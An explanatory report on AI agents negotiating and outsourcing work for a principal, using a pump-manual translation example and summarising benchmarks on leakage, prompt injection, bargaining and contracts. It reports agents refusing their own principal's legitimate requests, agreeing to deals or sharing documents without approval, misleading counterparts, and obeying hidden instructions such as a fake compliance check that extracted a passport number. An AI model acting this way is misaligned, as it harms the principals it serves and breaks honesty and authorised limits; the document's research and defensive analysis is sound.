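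Individual models differed widely from the average for the passed check. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o disclosed much less after the check passed than before. The hardware and checks were simulated, and the claim of security came from the agent's own instructions, so the test doesn't show that a counterparty could get the same effect by claiming to be secure. It still seems unwise to leave the decision to the model. Ordinary software can verify the hardware and withhold the manual if the check fails.

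### What agents let slip

Even with a good brief, the first agent may reveal in conversation what the brief leaves out. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which stated their principal's limit to the other side in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. All but one revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. When the other side's messages contained hidden instructions, the models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. One message posed as an automated compliance check and asked for a customer's passport number and address, and the agent sent both. A translation agent could ask for the end customer's name in the same way.

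An agent can also give away a secret without stating it. Li and Shi count it as a failure when an agent remarks that a seller seems motivated, or when it keeps the limit out of the conversation but writes it into a listing. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) uses the term *preference leakage* for clues in a buyer agent's dialogue that let a seller estimate what the buyer would pay. If the first agent asks three times whether Friday is certain and never asks about a discount, the translation agent can infer that the deadline matters more than the price.

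Long conversations make this worse. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) paired agents that each held about 147 facts about an invented person, and had one carry out a task such as negotiating with a landlord. Leakage rose up to threefold as conversations went from one round to six. Models that shared more of the facts needed for the task also leaked more unnecessary ones. The model that shared the most revealed about 46% of the necessary facts and 4.7% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 25% and 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

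Whether the recipient is a person or an AI agent may also affect how much a model leaks. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, told four models that the recipient of some personal records was one or the other. In plain text, 83.3% of responses leaked something when the recipient was a person, and 94.8% did when it was an agent. In JSON, a structured data format, the rates were almost the same (82.6% and 83.1%). The high rates come from scenarios designed to extract data, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o leaked about as much to a human engineer as to an agent, so the technical setting may explain the effect better than the recipient being a machine. For company records, the rates were above 95% for both kinds of recipient.

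The first agent also reveals information to parties it isn't talking to. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave research agents questions that required both private company documents and web searches. A second model saw only the searches and tried to work out what was in the documents. In one example, an agent searches twice for a grocer's online growth in 2020, then for something else involving "15%". Each search reveals little alone, but together they suggest that the grocer's online growth was 15%. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, leaked private information in 34.0% of tasks. Telling it to be careful reduced that only to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less. A translation agent that looks up the manual's part names one by one gives similar clues to anyone who can see its searches.

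### Training an agent to be loyal

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) treats loyalty as control over information in both directions. An agent fails its principal when it leaks information that the other side can exploit, or when it bases a decision on manipulative information. GPT-5.5 did both, revealing a renter's budget and lease constraints during a negotiation and changing its financial advice in response to invented endorsements and false urgency. With the manual, an agent would fail in the first way by mentioning the tender, and in the second by paying for an express service because the translation agent claims that its last slot is about to be taken.

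The benchmark has 10,298 cases in six areas, including bargaining and financial advice. In the leakage cases, the agent gets a task, the facts it needs to share and some private facts it should protect. A second model sees the other side's opening message and the agent's reply, and tries to reconstruct the private facts. A judge then scores how much of each fact the second model recovered, giving sensitive facts up to three times the weight of minor ones. If a reply states the budget (weight 3), hints at the deadline (weight 2, one third recovered) and conceals the tender (weight 3), its leakage is (3 + 0.67 + 0) / 8, or about 46%.

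In the manipulation cases, the agent chooses among several options after reading both sound evidence and planted material. The right choice is the one the sound evidence alone supports.

Huang and colleagues also trained three small open models. In the leakage cases, the reward was the task progress score minus half the leakage score, which depended on the opponent's reconstruction of the private facts. In the manipulation cases, the reward depended on making the right choice and giving reasons drawn from sound evidence. The arrows in the table show the effect of training.

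| Model | Task progress | Leakage | Right choice despite manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 11% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 19% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% → 63% | 37% → 6% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin-8B | 51% → 62% | 57% → 13% | 52% → 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% → 60% | 58% → 19% | 54% → 66% |

Prompting the models to be loyal worked less reliably. It cut Llama's leakage to 19% but left Marin's at 57% and slightly raised Claude Opus 4.8's. When the trained models still leaked, they typically added a supporting detail that nobody had asked for, such as the reason given in "Please deliver by Friday, since the bids close that evening."

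The training results suggest that the link between doing the task and leaking is looser than Sharma and colleagues believe. They consider it a structural feature of current systems, and Li and Shi found that their own fixes only traded leaks for excessive refusals. But all three of Huang and colleagues' models got better at the task and leaked less. On Li and Shi's test, the trained Qwen3-4B failed in 12.0% of cases, down from 41.7%, mostly because it stopped refusing its own principal's requests, and it didn't leak more. Gurung and colleagues got a similar result for web searches. Training for correct answers alone raised leakage from 34.0% to 51.8%, but adding a penalty for leaks brought it down to 6.5% and still raised the share of fully solved tasks from 48.7% to 58.1%. The model trained with the penalty made more searches but named the company in far fewer of them.

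*Loyal Agents* doesn't settle the manufacturer's dilemma, however, because its private facts are never needed for the task. A perfect agent can protect all of them without doing the task any worse, whereas mentioning the tender would improve the translation a little. The reward also uses a fixed weight, chosen so that revealing two thirds of the secrets is no worse than losing a third of the task's progress. That is much too lenient for a tender worth 25 times as much as the manual. The scores also cover only single replies, so they may understate what leaks over a longer exchange.

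### Saying too little, or something false

An agent that guards its owner's secrets too closely can make a shared task fail. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents with different owners a shared goal, such as a joint schedule, and gave each agent secrets to keep. When GPT-5.1 started the conversation, the pairs completed 71% of the tasks, compared with 82% when they had no secrets to keep. They completed the task while keeping the secrets in only 54% of cases. For weaker models, the effect of secrets on completion was mixed.

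The agent that starts the conversation seems to matter most. With Qwen-3-32B as its partner, GPT-5.1 achieved both aims in 54% of the tasks when it started and in 30% when Qwen started. That is fairly good news for the manufacturer, which can choose its own agent more freely than the one it hires.

In about 35% of the cases that Park and colleagues sampled, an agent was so vague that its partner kept asking for clarification and the work stalled. Worse, 41% of the sampled task failures came from details that an agent had invented because it couldn't reveal the real ones. If the translation agent asks who will read the manual, for example, "various stakeholders" is useless, and "maintenance staff" is false and would produce a text in the wrong style. "Specialist engineers, but I can't name the customer" protects the tender and still tells the translator what kind of reader to write for.

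Models also mislead on purpose when they bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a judge rate the honesty of five models from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying and 1 means misleading but technically true. When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Training a small model to make more profit lowered its honesty further, by up to 0.72 points. Huang and colleagues found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of their own models' replies, with similar rates before and after training. Their reward depended on task progress and leakage instead of profit, so an agent can probably learn to keep secrets without becoming less honest.

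About three quarters of the worst breaches in Park and colleagues' test came in an agent's first three messages. The manufacturer can therefore prevent many of them by approving the opening brief, ideally as a form with fixed fields and no space for background. For later questions, the first agent needs a short list of facts it may share. If the translation agent asks for anything else, the first agent should say it can't answer, and go back to the manufacturer only if the work can't continue without that information.

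## Splitting a task among several providers

A brief can leave out the tender, but the translation agent still has to read the manual, which describes an unreleased pump in detail. The first agent can limit what any one company learns by splitting the manual among several companies' translation agents.

It might cut the manual into three parts: installation; operation and maintenance; and safety and technical data. It replaces the manufacturer's name, the model number and other identifying details with neutral codes, and keeps the key. When the German translations come back, it restores the names, repairs the cross-references and joins the parts on the manufacturer's computers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks that need little context are easier to separate like this and can go to less trusted agents, which applies more to a parts list than to a maintenance chapter.

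### The odds of a leak

Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of leaking whatever it receives. If one provider translates everything, the chance that the whole manual leaks is 5%. If three providers each translate one part and leak independently, the chance that all three parts leak is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But because three companies now hold part of the manual, the chance that at least one part leaks is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

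Splitting a task helps only if the parts reveal less separately than they do together. If each of three parts carried a third of the harm, splitting would not change the average harm, since three 5% chances of a third of the harm average out to the same amount as one 5% chance of all of it.

Suppose a leak of the whole manual would cost the manufacturer the tender's $50,000 profit. With one provider, the expected loss is $2,500. If a leak of one or two parts does a tenth of the damage, splitting cuts the expected loss to about $719. If any one part is enough to identify the tender, splitting raises the expected loss to about $7,131.

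These figures also assume that the providers are independent. If all three translation agents run on the same supplier's model, that supplier receives the whole manual. Suppose 2 of each provider's 5 percentage points of risk come from that shared supplier:

| Arrangement | Whole manual leaks | At least one part leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One provider | 5% | 5% |
| Three independent providers | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
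| Three providers with a shared supplier | 2.0% | 10.7% |

The whole manual is now 160 times as likely to leak as it would be with independent providers. A marketplace can be the common point too, because its operator sees three orders from one buyer on the same day. If one wallet pays for all three on a public blockchain, anyone can link the orders. The three translation agents might also hire the same terminology company without knowing it.

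Three different names in a listing are therefore weak evidence that the providers are independent. The first agent should ask each provider which model and subcontractors it uses, though it can't easily check the answers. The supplier of the first agent's own model also sees everything, unless that model runs on the manufacturer's computers.

### Removing names doesn't hide the purpose

*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes PAPILLON, a system in which a small local model strips private details from a question before asking a stronger remote model. PAPILLON maintained answer quality on 85.5% of queries and leaked 7.5% of the private information. Even a request without names can reveal what someone is trying to do.

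Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Without Telling* on 100 reasoning, planning and coding tasks. Even with names and figures removed, the remote model's first guess about the task's setting or the kind of problem was right 93% to 99% of the time. They then had the local model disguise the setting. For example, a question about sharing scarce medical supplies among hospitals became one about sharing GPUs among computing jobs, and the local model converted the answer back. With the disguise, the remote model's first guess about the setting was never right. The local models still solved every task, but the exchange took three to four times as much text. Disguising the setting doesn't work for the manual, because a translator needs the actual words.

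Yao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local vs. External*, tested a method in which a local model turns a sensitive biomedical or legal question into several general ones, sends those to a remote model, and combines the answers itself. One biomedical test scored answers out of 100 for their overlap with a reference answer. The score was 12.6 when the local model worked alone, 19.2 when the remote model saw the full question, and 16.4 with splitting. Splitting therefore kept about 58% of the gain from showing the remote model the full question.

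The gain in secrecy was small. An attacker who saw only the general questions picked the right source text from among decoys 18.4% of the time, compared with 21.5% when the system only filtered out sensitive details. However, all the questions went to one provider. Yao and colleagues think using several could protect more, but they didn't test it.

### What splitting does to the German

Agents that translate different parts of a manual may choose different terms. If one translates "relief valve" as *Überdruckventil* and another as *Sicherheitsventil*, a German engineer may look for two valves. A shared glossary would prevent this, but it would also give every provider the vocabulary of the whole manual.

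Some errors are visible only to someone who knows what the text is for. A pump's "head" is often the height to which it can lift water, or *Förderhöhe* in German. A translator who gets a table without the word "pump" might write *Kopf*, as in the head of a bolt, and nothing else in the table would show the mistake. The first agent has to catch such errors when it joins the parts, which takes some of the expertise it hired the providers for.

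### Compartments in human organisations

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided work in much the same way. The chemist Bill Wilcox recalls in *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2006) that staff at Oak Ridge, where the project separated uranium, called the metal only by its codename, "Tuballoy".

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how dangerous this became. Emilio Segrè, a colleague from the laboratory that designed the bomb, visited Oak Ridge because the staff there kept getting their measurements wrong. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. The Army knew how much uranium a bomb needed and believed the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, so that a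 far smaller amount in solution can start a deadly reaction. When an officer later asked Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics, Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them.

Companies also divide knowledge. Baldwin and Henkel (2015), in *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection*, model a firm whose workers might take its know-how. The firm can trust them, license the knowledge or pay them to stay loyal, and dividing the knowledge into modules changes the value of each option. *Slice to Protect* finds signs in trade data on car components that firms buy fewer components from each supplier so that none learns enough to copy them. The pattern reverses in countries with very weak legal protection, where firms buy only low-tech components.

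The comparison is only partly encouraging for the manufacturer. The Manhattan Project could send Segrè to look around the plant and threaten Wilcox with prison for talking, but the first agent can't inspect a translation company or threaten its staff with prison.

### Computing on data the provider can't read

Cryptography can hide the text from the provider altogether. With *fully homomorphic encryption*, the customer encrypts the input, the provider's computer calculates with the encrypted numbers, and only the customer can decrypt the result. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a time of 366 seconds to run 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, through a small language model on one H100 GPU. By November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had cut the time for the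 same model and input length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

At that speed, eight GPUs would need about 2.2 hours just to process a 30,000-word manual in separate 128-token blocks. Producing the German would take far longer, because a language model normally runs again for each token it produces. A larger and better model would be even slower.

*Secure multi-party computation* resembles splitting more closely. Suppose two servers must add 700 and 450 without seeing either number, and only the last four digits of any sum are kept. The customer splits 700 into 5,312 and 5,388, and 450 into 8,120 and 2,330. One server adds 5,312 and 8,120 to get 3,432, and the other adds 5,388 and 2,330 to get 7,718. These results add up to 1,150. Each server saw only numbers that look random, whereas a translator who gets a third of a manual can read that third. Running a language model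 this way takes many rounds of communication. Fan and colleagues note that the security also depends on the parties not colluding. *SharedRequest* (2026), which divides information about a prompt between two parties, makes the same assumption in its basic version.

The sealed hardware that Stephenson and colleagues proposed for showing secrets is much faster. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1–3% with a careful set-up and 30–40% with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting a low figure, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) also cites a slowdown of only 4–8% for the older H100. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services on such hardware because the encrypted methods are too slow for interactive use.

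*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the trend in sealed hardware has been to give up resistance to physical attack in return for speed, so customers still have to trust the cloud company that houses the machines. Sealed hardware and encryption also require the provider to change how it runs its model, whereas splitting works with any translation agent already on the market.

### What a provider can't do without the purpose

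A translation agent that hasn't been told about the tender can't adapt the translation for it, warn the manufacturer that the plan will fail, or judge whether to refuse the job.

Harmful work can be divided in the same way, so that each provider sees only a part that looks harmless. Tomašev and colleagues think harmful intent is hard to detect in isolated subtasks. They want agents to ask for more context when a request is ambiguous, and to refuse where appropriate. But an agent that refused every unexplained job would also turn away the manufacturer, which has a good reason to say little. Encryption makes the problem worse, because a provider can't screen text it can't read.

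### Customer checks, purpose categories and shared records

A marketplace could verify who is behind each order, much as banks check their customers. This discourages abuse because investigators can trace the customer afterwards, but it doesn't show what the order is for. It also reveals to the operator that this manufacturer is having a manual translated into German, which may be all a rival bidder needs to know.

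A separate identity service could reduce that drawback by certifying that the buyer is a registered company and revealing the company's name only if a court demands it. The service would have the buyer's name but would not see the text. Tomašev and colleagues propose that every participant sign its messages with a cryptographic identifier. But if the manufacturer used the same identifier for all three parts, anyone who saw the orders could link them.

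The buyer could also state a purpose category. From a category such as "technical documentation for industrial machinery", a provider can work out which rules apply but learns little else. A narrower category is more useful for screening but exposes more. For example, if a marketplace handles 400 German translations in a week, perhaps 40 concern machinery and only three concern pumps. A buyer can lie about the category, but would be easier to hold responsible if the false statement were signed.

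Providers would learn most by comparing records. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with agents that each held one harmless table, such as customers' names or their purchases. A questioner tried to combine the agents' answers, sometimes to infer something sensitive and sometimes for a harmless purpose. The agents defended themselves in three ways:

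| Defence | Sensitive requests blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent reasons alone | 31–39% for two of the models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also guesses the questioner's aim | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents pool their records and any one can veto | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Pooling blocked nearly as many sensitive requests as guessing did and interfered with fewer harmless ones. The agents were protecting data rather than deciding which jobs to accept, so the percentages may not apply to a marketplace. Competing companies may also be unwilling to share their customers' orders.

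Pooled records would undo the split for the manufacturer, since whoever holds them can put the three parts back together. Providers could instead share only a category and a coded customer number, and reveal the text only when several of them raise an alarm. That would protect the manufacturer better but miss some harmful combinations, because the important clues may be in the text.

### When splitting is worth it

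In the previous section's example, a brief with only the requirements gave the manufacturer an 85% chance of getting a usable translation worth $2,000 for $1,100, so the expected gain was $600. If splitting the task lowers that chance to 75% and raises the total cost to $1,250, including the work of joining the parts, the expected gain falls by $350 to $250.

With three independent providers and the $50,000 tender, splitting is worth the $350 if a partial leak does less than about 30% of the damage of a full one. At 10%, splitting saves about $1,781 in expected losses, or about $1,063 even with the shared supplier. But the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that a reader could guess a good deal from one chapter without names, so the manufacturer shouldn't assume that a partial leak would do as little as 10% of the damage.

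Splitting is easiest to justify for work such as converting tables or checking parts lists, where each piece means little alone and the first agent can join the pieces without expert help. The work should also be ordinary enough that a provider can decide whether to accept it without knowing its purpose. If a mistake could injure someone, as with the safety warnings, the translator should know what the machine does, even if it never learns who is buying it.

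For this manual, the manufacturer can probably do better if the first agent translates the most revealing chapter, the technical data, itself, has an employee edit the translation, and sends everything else to a single provider. If a leak of the text sent out would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $250, compared with $719 for the three-way split. One translator would also handle all the safety warnings and maintenance instructions.

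## Bargaining with an agent loyal to the other side

Once the first agent has decided what to send out, it has to agree on a price with the translation agent. Suppose the translation agent's owner would accept no less than $900 for the job, and the manufacturer would pay no more than $2,000. These are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices they would still accept. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, so the two agents bargain over how to divide the $1,100 difference.

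The manufacturer's reservation price, the most it should pay, can fall during the negotiation even if its budget stays the same. If an equally good translation agent offers to do the job for $1,400, the manufacturer's agent should no longer pay anyone $1,700. The manufacturer's agent therefore has to compare offers, update its limit, resist pressure, and tell the manufacturer truthfully what the other side has offered.

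### Why a helpful model gives in

If the first agent helps whoever it is talking to, it will mostly help the translation agent when the two negotiate. Li and Shi blame this habit on training with human feedback, which also makes chatbots agree with their users' mistaken opinions. In their used-car example, the agent reveals the seller's $12,000 minimum and then accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens to walk away. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

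Li and Shi tried to prevent this with a prompt of seven rules. One tells the agent to treat the other side as a stranger and not to take its urgency as proof of anything. Another tells it to keep its offers strictly inside the principal's limit, since an offer exactly at the limit reveals the limit. The prompt made no reliable difference across the nine models that already did fairly well, and the three that refused too much got worse. It also led some agents to mistake their own principal for the opponent and refuse a legitimate request. This happened in 9 of 12 tests designed to provoke it, and labelling each message to show who the agent was talking to reduced that to 3.

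Training a model to bargain harder can have side effects. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Li and Shi take this as support for an inherent trade-off between honesty and bargaining skill. One training programme is weak evidence for that, and Huang and colleagues taught models to keep secrets without making them less honest. Still, Anthropic's experience suggests that the manufacturer should test its agent again after every model update, because an update that improves the model overall may make it worse at negotiating.

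### A market where Claude traded with Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude first interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each participant got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, a workplace chat service, and their owners couldn't step in.

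Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met and exchanged the goods.

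Anthropic compared the models on the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. If the gap grew in proportion to the price, it would be almost $190 on a $1,500 translation, but nobody has shown that it does.

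Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

### Why the losers didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher. A split at least this favourable to Opus would occur about one time in six if the model made no difference to preferences.

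*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) explains that people could see the deal they got, but not the one they might have got. That would be true of the manufacturer, but it doesn't quite fit the experiment, because the survey showed participants the results of all four markets. The amounts may have been too small for participants to care about. A broken bike also has no standard price, so $38 and $65 can probably both look fair.

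The participants were volunteers trading cheap second-hand goods with colleagues at the same company. No business on the other side had tuned its agent to earn as much as possible. A translation company would have a reason to do that, which could make the gap larger than in the experiment. But translation has a clearer market price than a used bike, so a bad deal might be easier to spot.

A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices send agents to trade books. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent ranked pairs of books in the same order as the owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. When Anthropic reran the markets with other models and instructions, the choice of model again affected bargaining results more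 than the instructions did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly finds that more capable models get more value out of supply-chain contracts and are better at avoiding contracts that are worse for them than no deal.

The manufacturer can state its deadline and budget, but it may never have told its agent how much it would pay to get the manual a day earlier. The agent needs to know that if the translation agent offers express delivery for another $150.

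### The first offer usually wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as outdoor seating, and gets no value from a purchase that is missing even one of them. The customer's agent searches, questions the businesses' agents, receives proposals and pays for one.

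Agents accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. They almost never chose the third. Even in the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. An owner in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from lowering the price. A translation agent that quotes $1,800 within a second could beat one that would quote $1,300 after studying a sample for an hour.

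These percentages don't show how much the customers lost, since customers lose nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. A separate test gives a better idea of the loss. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list includes more poor matches, whose early proposals the models then accept. With three well-matched businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

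All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models were harder to steer in the CAVEAT marketplaces, so they may also be slower to accept offers.

The opening price matters as well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several terms at once, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. The agents worked out early and accurately what the other side valued, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. The first agent might, for instance, correctly infer that the translation agent cares most about quick payment, then offer it without asking for a lower price in return. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual moves looked cleverer, but the final deals were no more efficient.

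### Five duties and how often models breach them

An agent can reach a deal within budget and still represent its principal poorly. Liu's negotiation test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, checks whether agents meet five duties from American agency law, which governs people who act for others. It pairs each of 252 situations with seven tactics used by a scripted counterpart, for 1,764 scenarios in total. A simulated principal answers when the agent asks for approval.

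The middle column shows how each duty applies to the manual. The last column gives the range across Liu's 17 models, except for diligence, which has only the overall rate.

| Duty | What it requires for the manual | What the models did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Never agree to a price beyond the current limit | Broke the limit in 1–26% of negotiations |
| Authority | Get approval where the manufacturer has asked for it | Agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without approval in 2–23% |
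| Confidentiality | Keep the limit and the tender secret | Stated the limit in 2–80% |
| Candour | Report the other side's offers accurately | Asked the principal to approve an amount the other side hadn't offered in 0–27% |
| Diligence | Take the matter higher when the other side stonewalls | Did so in 56% of such cases |

The candour figure is the least reliable, because it also counts cases where an agent asks its principal to approve the agent's own counter-offer. The figure was 7% or lower for every model but one.

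Liu's main score, *faithful success*, requires the right outcome and no breach of the first three duties. The right outcome is usually a deal within the limit, but in a tenth of the scenarios no such deal exists and the agent should walk away. A careful rule-based agent succeeded in 92% of scenarios. The models ranged from 6% to 75%, with Gemma-4-26B-A4B scoring highest. Models that closed more deals generally scored higher, so the share of deals closed is a fair way to compare models. But closing a particular deal is weak evidence that the agent was faithful in it, because 48% of all agreements breached at least one of the three duties.

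Faithful agents can still get poor prices. On average, Gemma got only 32% of the best achievable gain, while the rule-based agent got 70%. If the best possible price for the manual were $1,000, Gemma would pay $1,680 and the rule-based agent $1,300. These prices are only a rough guide because the averages count a failed negotiation as 0.

Instructions hidden in the other side's messages lowered faithful success the most, by 12 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent. Stonewalling lowered it by 9 points and an extreme opening offer by 7. False urgency and invented rules had no measurable effect on average. A translation agent that falsely claims its last slot is about to go may therefore be less dangerous than one that opens with an extreme price of $2,500.

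Models also sometimes broke a limit that had changed. The principal tightened the limit partway through in 30% of the situations, and 13% of the agreements reached after that met the old limit but not the new one. In the manual example, this would mean accepting $1,700 after the $1,400 offer had arrived.

Liu ran the models with reasoning switched off or low, and none was a leading commercial model, so the best current agents may do considerably better.

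### Why the tests rank models differently

Qwen3.5-27B was the worst of the 13 models in Li and Shi's test, failing in 75% of cases, but it came fifth of 17 in Liu's. The rankings probably differ because Li and Shi also penalise models for refusing their own principal's requests. Liu's scenarios are all negotiations, and Qwen3.5-27B reached a deal 74% of the time.

Results also depend on the opponent. Li and Shi use a language model as the other side, and a small model they had trained failed in 33 of 108 cases against Claude Sonnet, 38 against GPT-5 and 49 against Gemini 3 Flash. Liu's scripted opponent avoids this variation and makes it possible to measure how much one disclosure hurts the side that makes it, but it represents only one style of bargaining.

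Project Deal is the only one of the four studies with real goods and real owners, and the random assignment of models makes its price gaps convincing. It doesn't report how often agents broke their instructions, because Anthropic didn't score that. Magentic Marketplace covers every step from search to payment, and its design includes a known best choice for each customer. However, it attributes losses to agents' mistakes and doesn't examine conflicts of interest between an agent and its own principal.

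In all four tests, a lower price is simply better for the buyer. With the manual, however, an owner whose agent has conceded $500 can recover the money by using a cheaper model or skipping the human review. The buyer's agent could therefore negotiate a lower price but get a worse German translation, and none of these tests would penalize it for that.

### Getting a fair price for the manual

The software that makes payments, not the model, should enforce the manufacturer's limit. Liu tried several remedies on Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties in the prompt made no significant difference, and Li and Shi's prompt cut the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 59% to 26%. Code that checked whether binding steps were authorised prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop the model from revealing the limit because it didn't check the messages.

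The manufacturer can reduce that risk by withholding the $2,000 figure from the model. It could let the first agent accept any price up to $1,300 and require it to check before accepting more. The payment software would hold the real limit, and the most the model could reveal is $1,300, which would be a good price. If a better offer arrives, the software can lower the limit at once, without relying on the model to remember.

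The first agent should also collect several offers before accepting one. Suppose quotes from equally good translation agents are spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000. The lowest of n quotes then averages 1,000 + 1,000/(n + 1) dollars, which is $1,500 for one quote, $1,250 for three and about $1,143 for six. If each quote costs $20 to obtain and check, the agent should collect six, because the sixth saves about $24 on average and a seventh would save only about $18. If the agent sets a closing time and compares no quotes until then, answering first gives no advantage. The quotes should all cover the same work, including any human review, because otherwise the lowest may come from the owner who plans to do the least.

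Even if the manufacturer gets several quotes, they may all be too high. Baronchelli cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating with one another. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language models. The manufacturer therefore needs a price from outside the marketplace, such as its last translation invoice or a human agency's rate per word. It can get either without mentioning the tender. If an agency would charge $1,300, a price of $1,600 looks like a poor deal even though it is within a $2,000 budget.

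Finally, the manufacturer should be able to read a complete log of the negotiation, with every offer in the other side's own words. A summary by the first agent isn't enough, since it may contain the mistake. Even then, the log protects the manufacturer only if the reader forms an independent view. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent randomly assigned to favour one option, and they went with that option 86% of the time. Whoever approves the price should therefore see the offers and the outside price before the first agent's recommendation.

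## Writing the contract and settling who is liable

Suppose the two agents have agreed on $1,300 for the translation. They still have to settle what counts as a finished job, who else may work on it, and who pays if the German is wrong or the tender leaks.

### Terms for the whole chain

The parties can write many of these terms in a form that software can process. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a format that lists the input, the form of the output, a minimum quality and weighted success conditions. In its example, a code-review agent must correctly identify at least 80% of the problems. Work that reaches the minimum quality can still fail if it misses another condition.

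The table below shows what the main terms for the manual might be. The last column lists what the translation company has to require from the terminology company. Lawyers call such terms *flow-down clauses* because each party must impose them on the next.

| Term | What the translation company promises | What it must demand from the terminology company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | A complete German text for specialist engineers by Friday at noon | German terms for the listed parts and limits by Wednesday |
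| Acceptance test | All sections and figures are there, the terms match the glossary, and a reviewer approves the safety warnings | Every term comes with a source, such as a German standard |
| Subcontracting | Only the terminology check, and only to a company the manufacturer has approved | None |
| Confidentiality | No disclosure, no training on the text, deletion after 30 days | The same, and the manufacturer can enforce it directly |
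| Remedies | Free corrections, and compensation backed by insurance | The same |

If the terminology company leaked the part names and the manufacturer had no right to enforce confidentiality directly, the manufacturer would have a contract claim only against the translation company.

Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the hired side as well, with compensation for cancelled jobs and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. If the German buyer calls off the tender on day two, for instance, the manufacturer would still pay for the finished chapters. The parties should also agree in advance how the manufacturer can follow the work. For sensitive jobs, a trusted service could confirm progress without showing anyone the raw logs.

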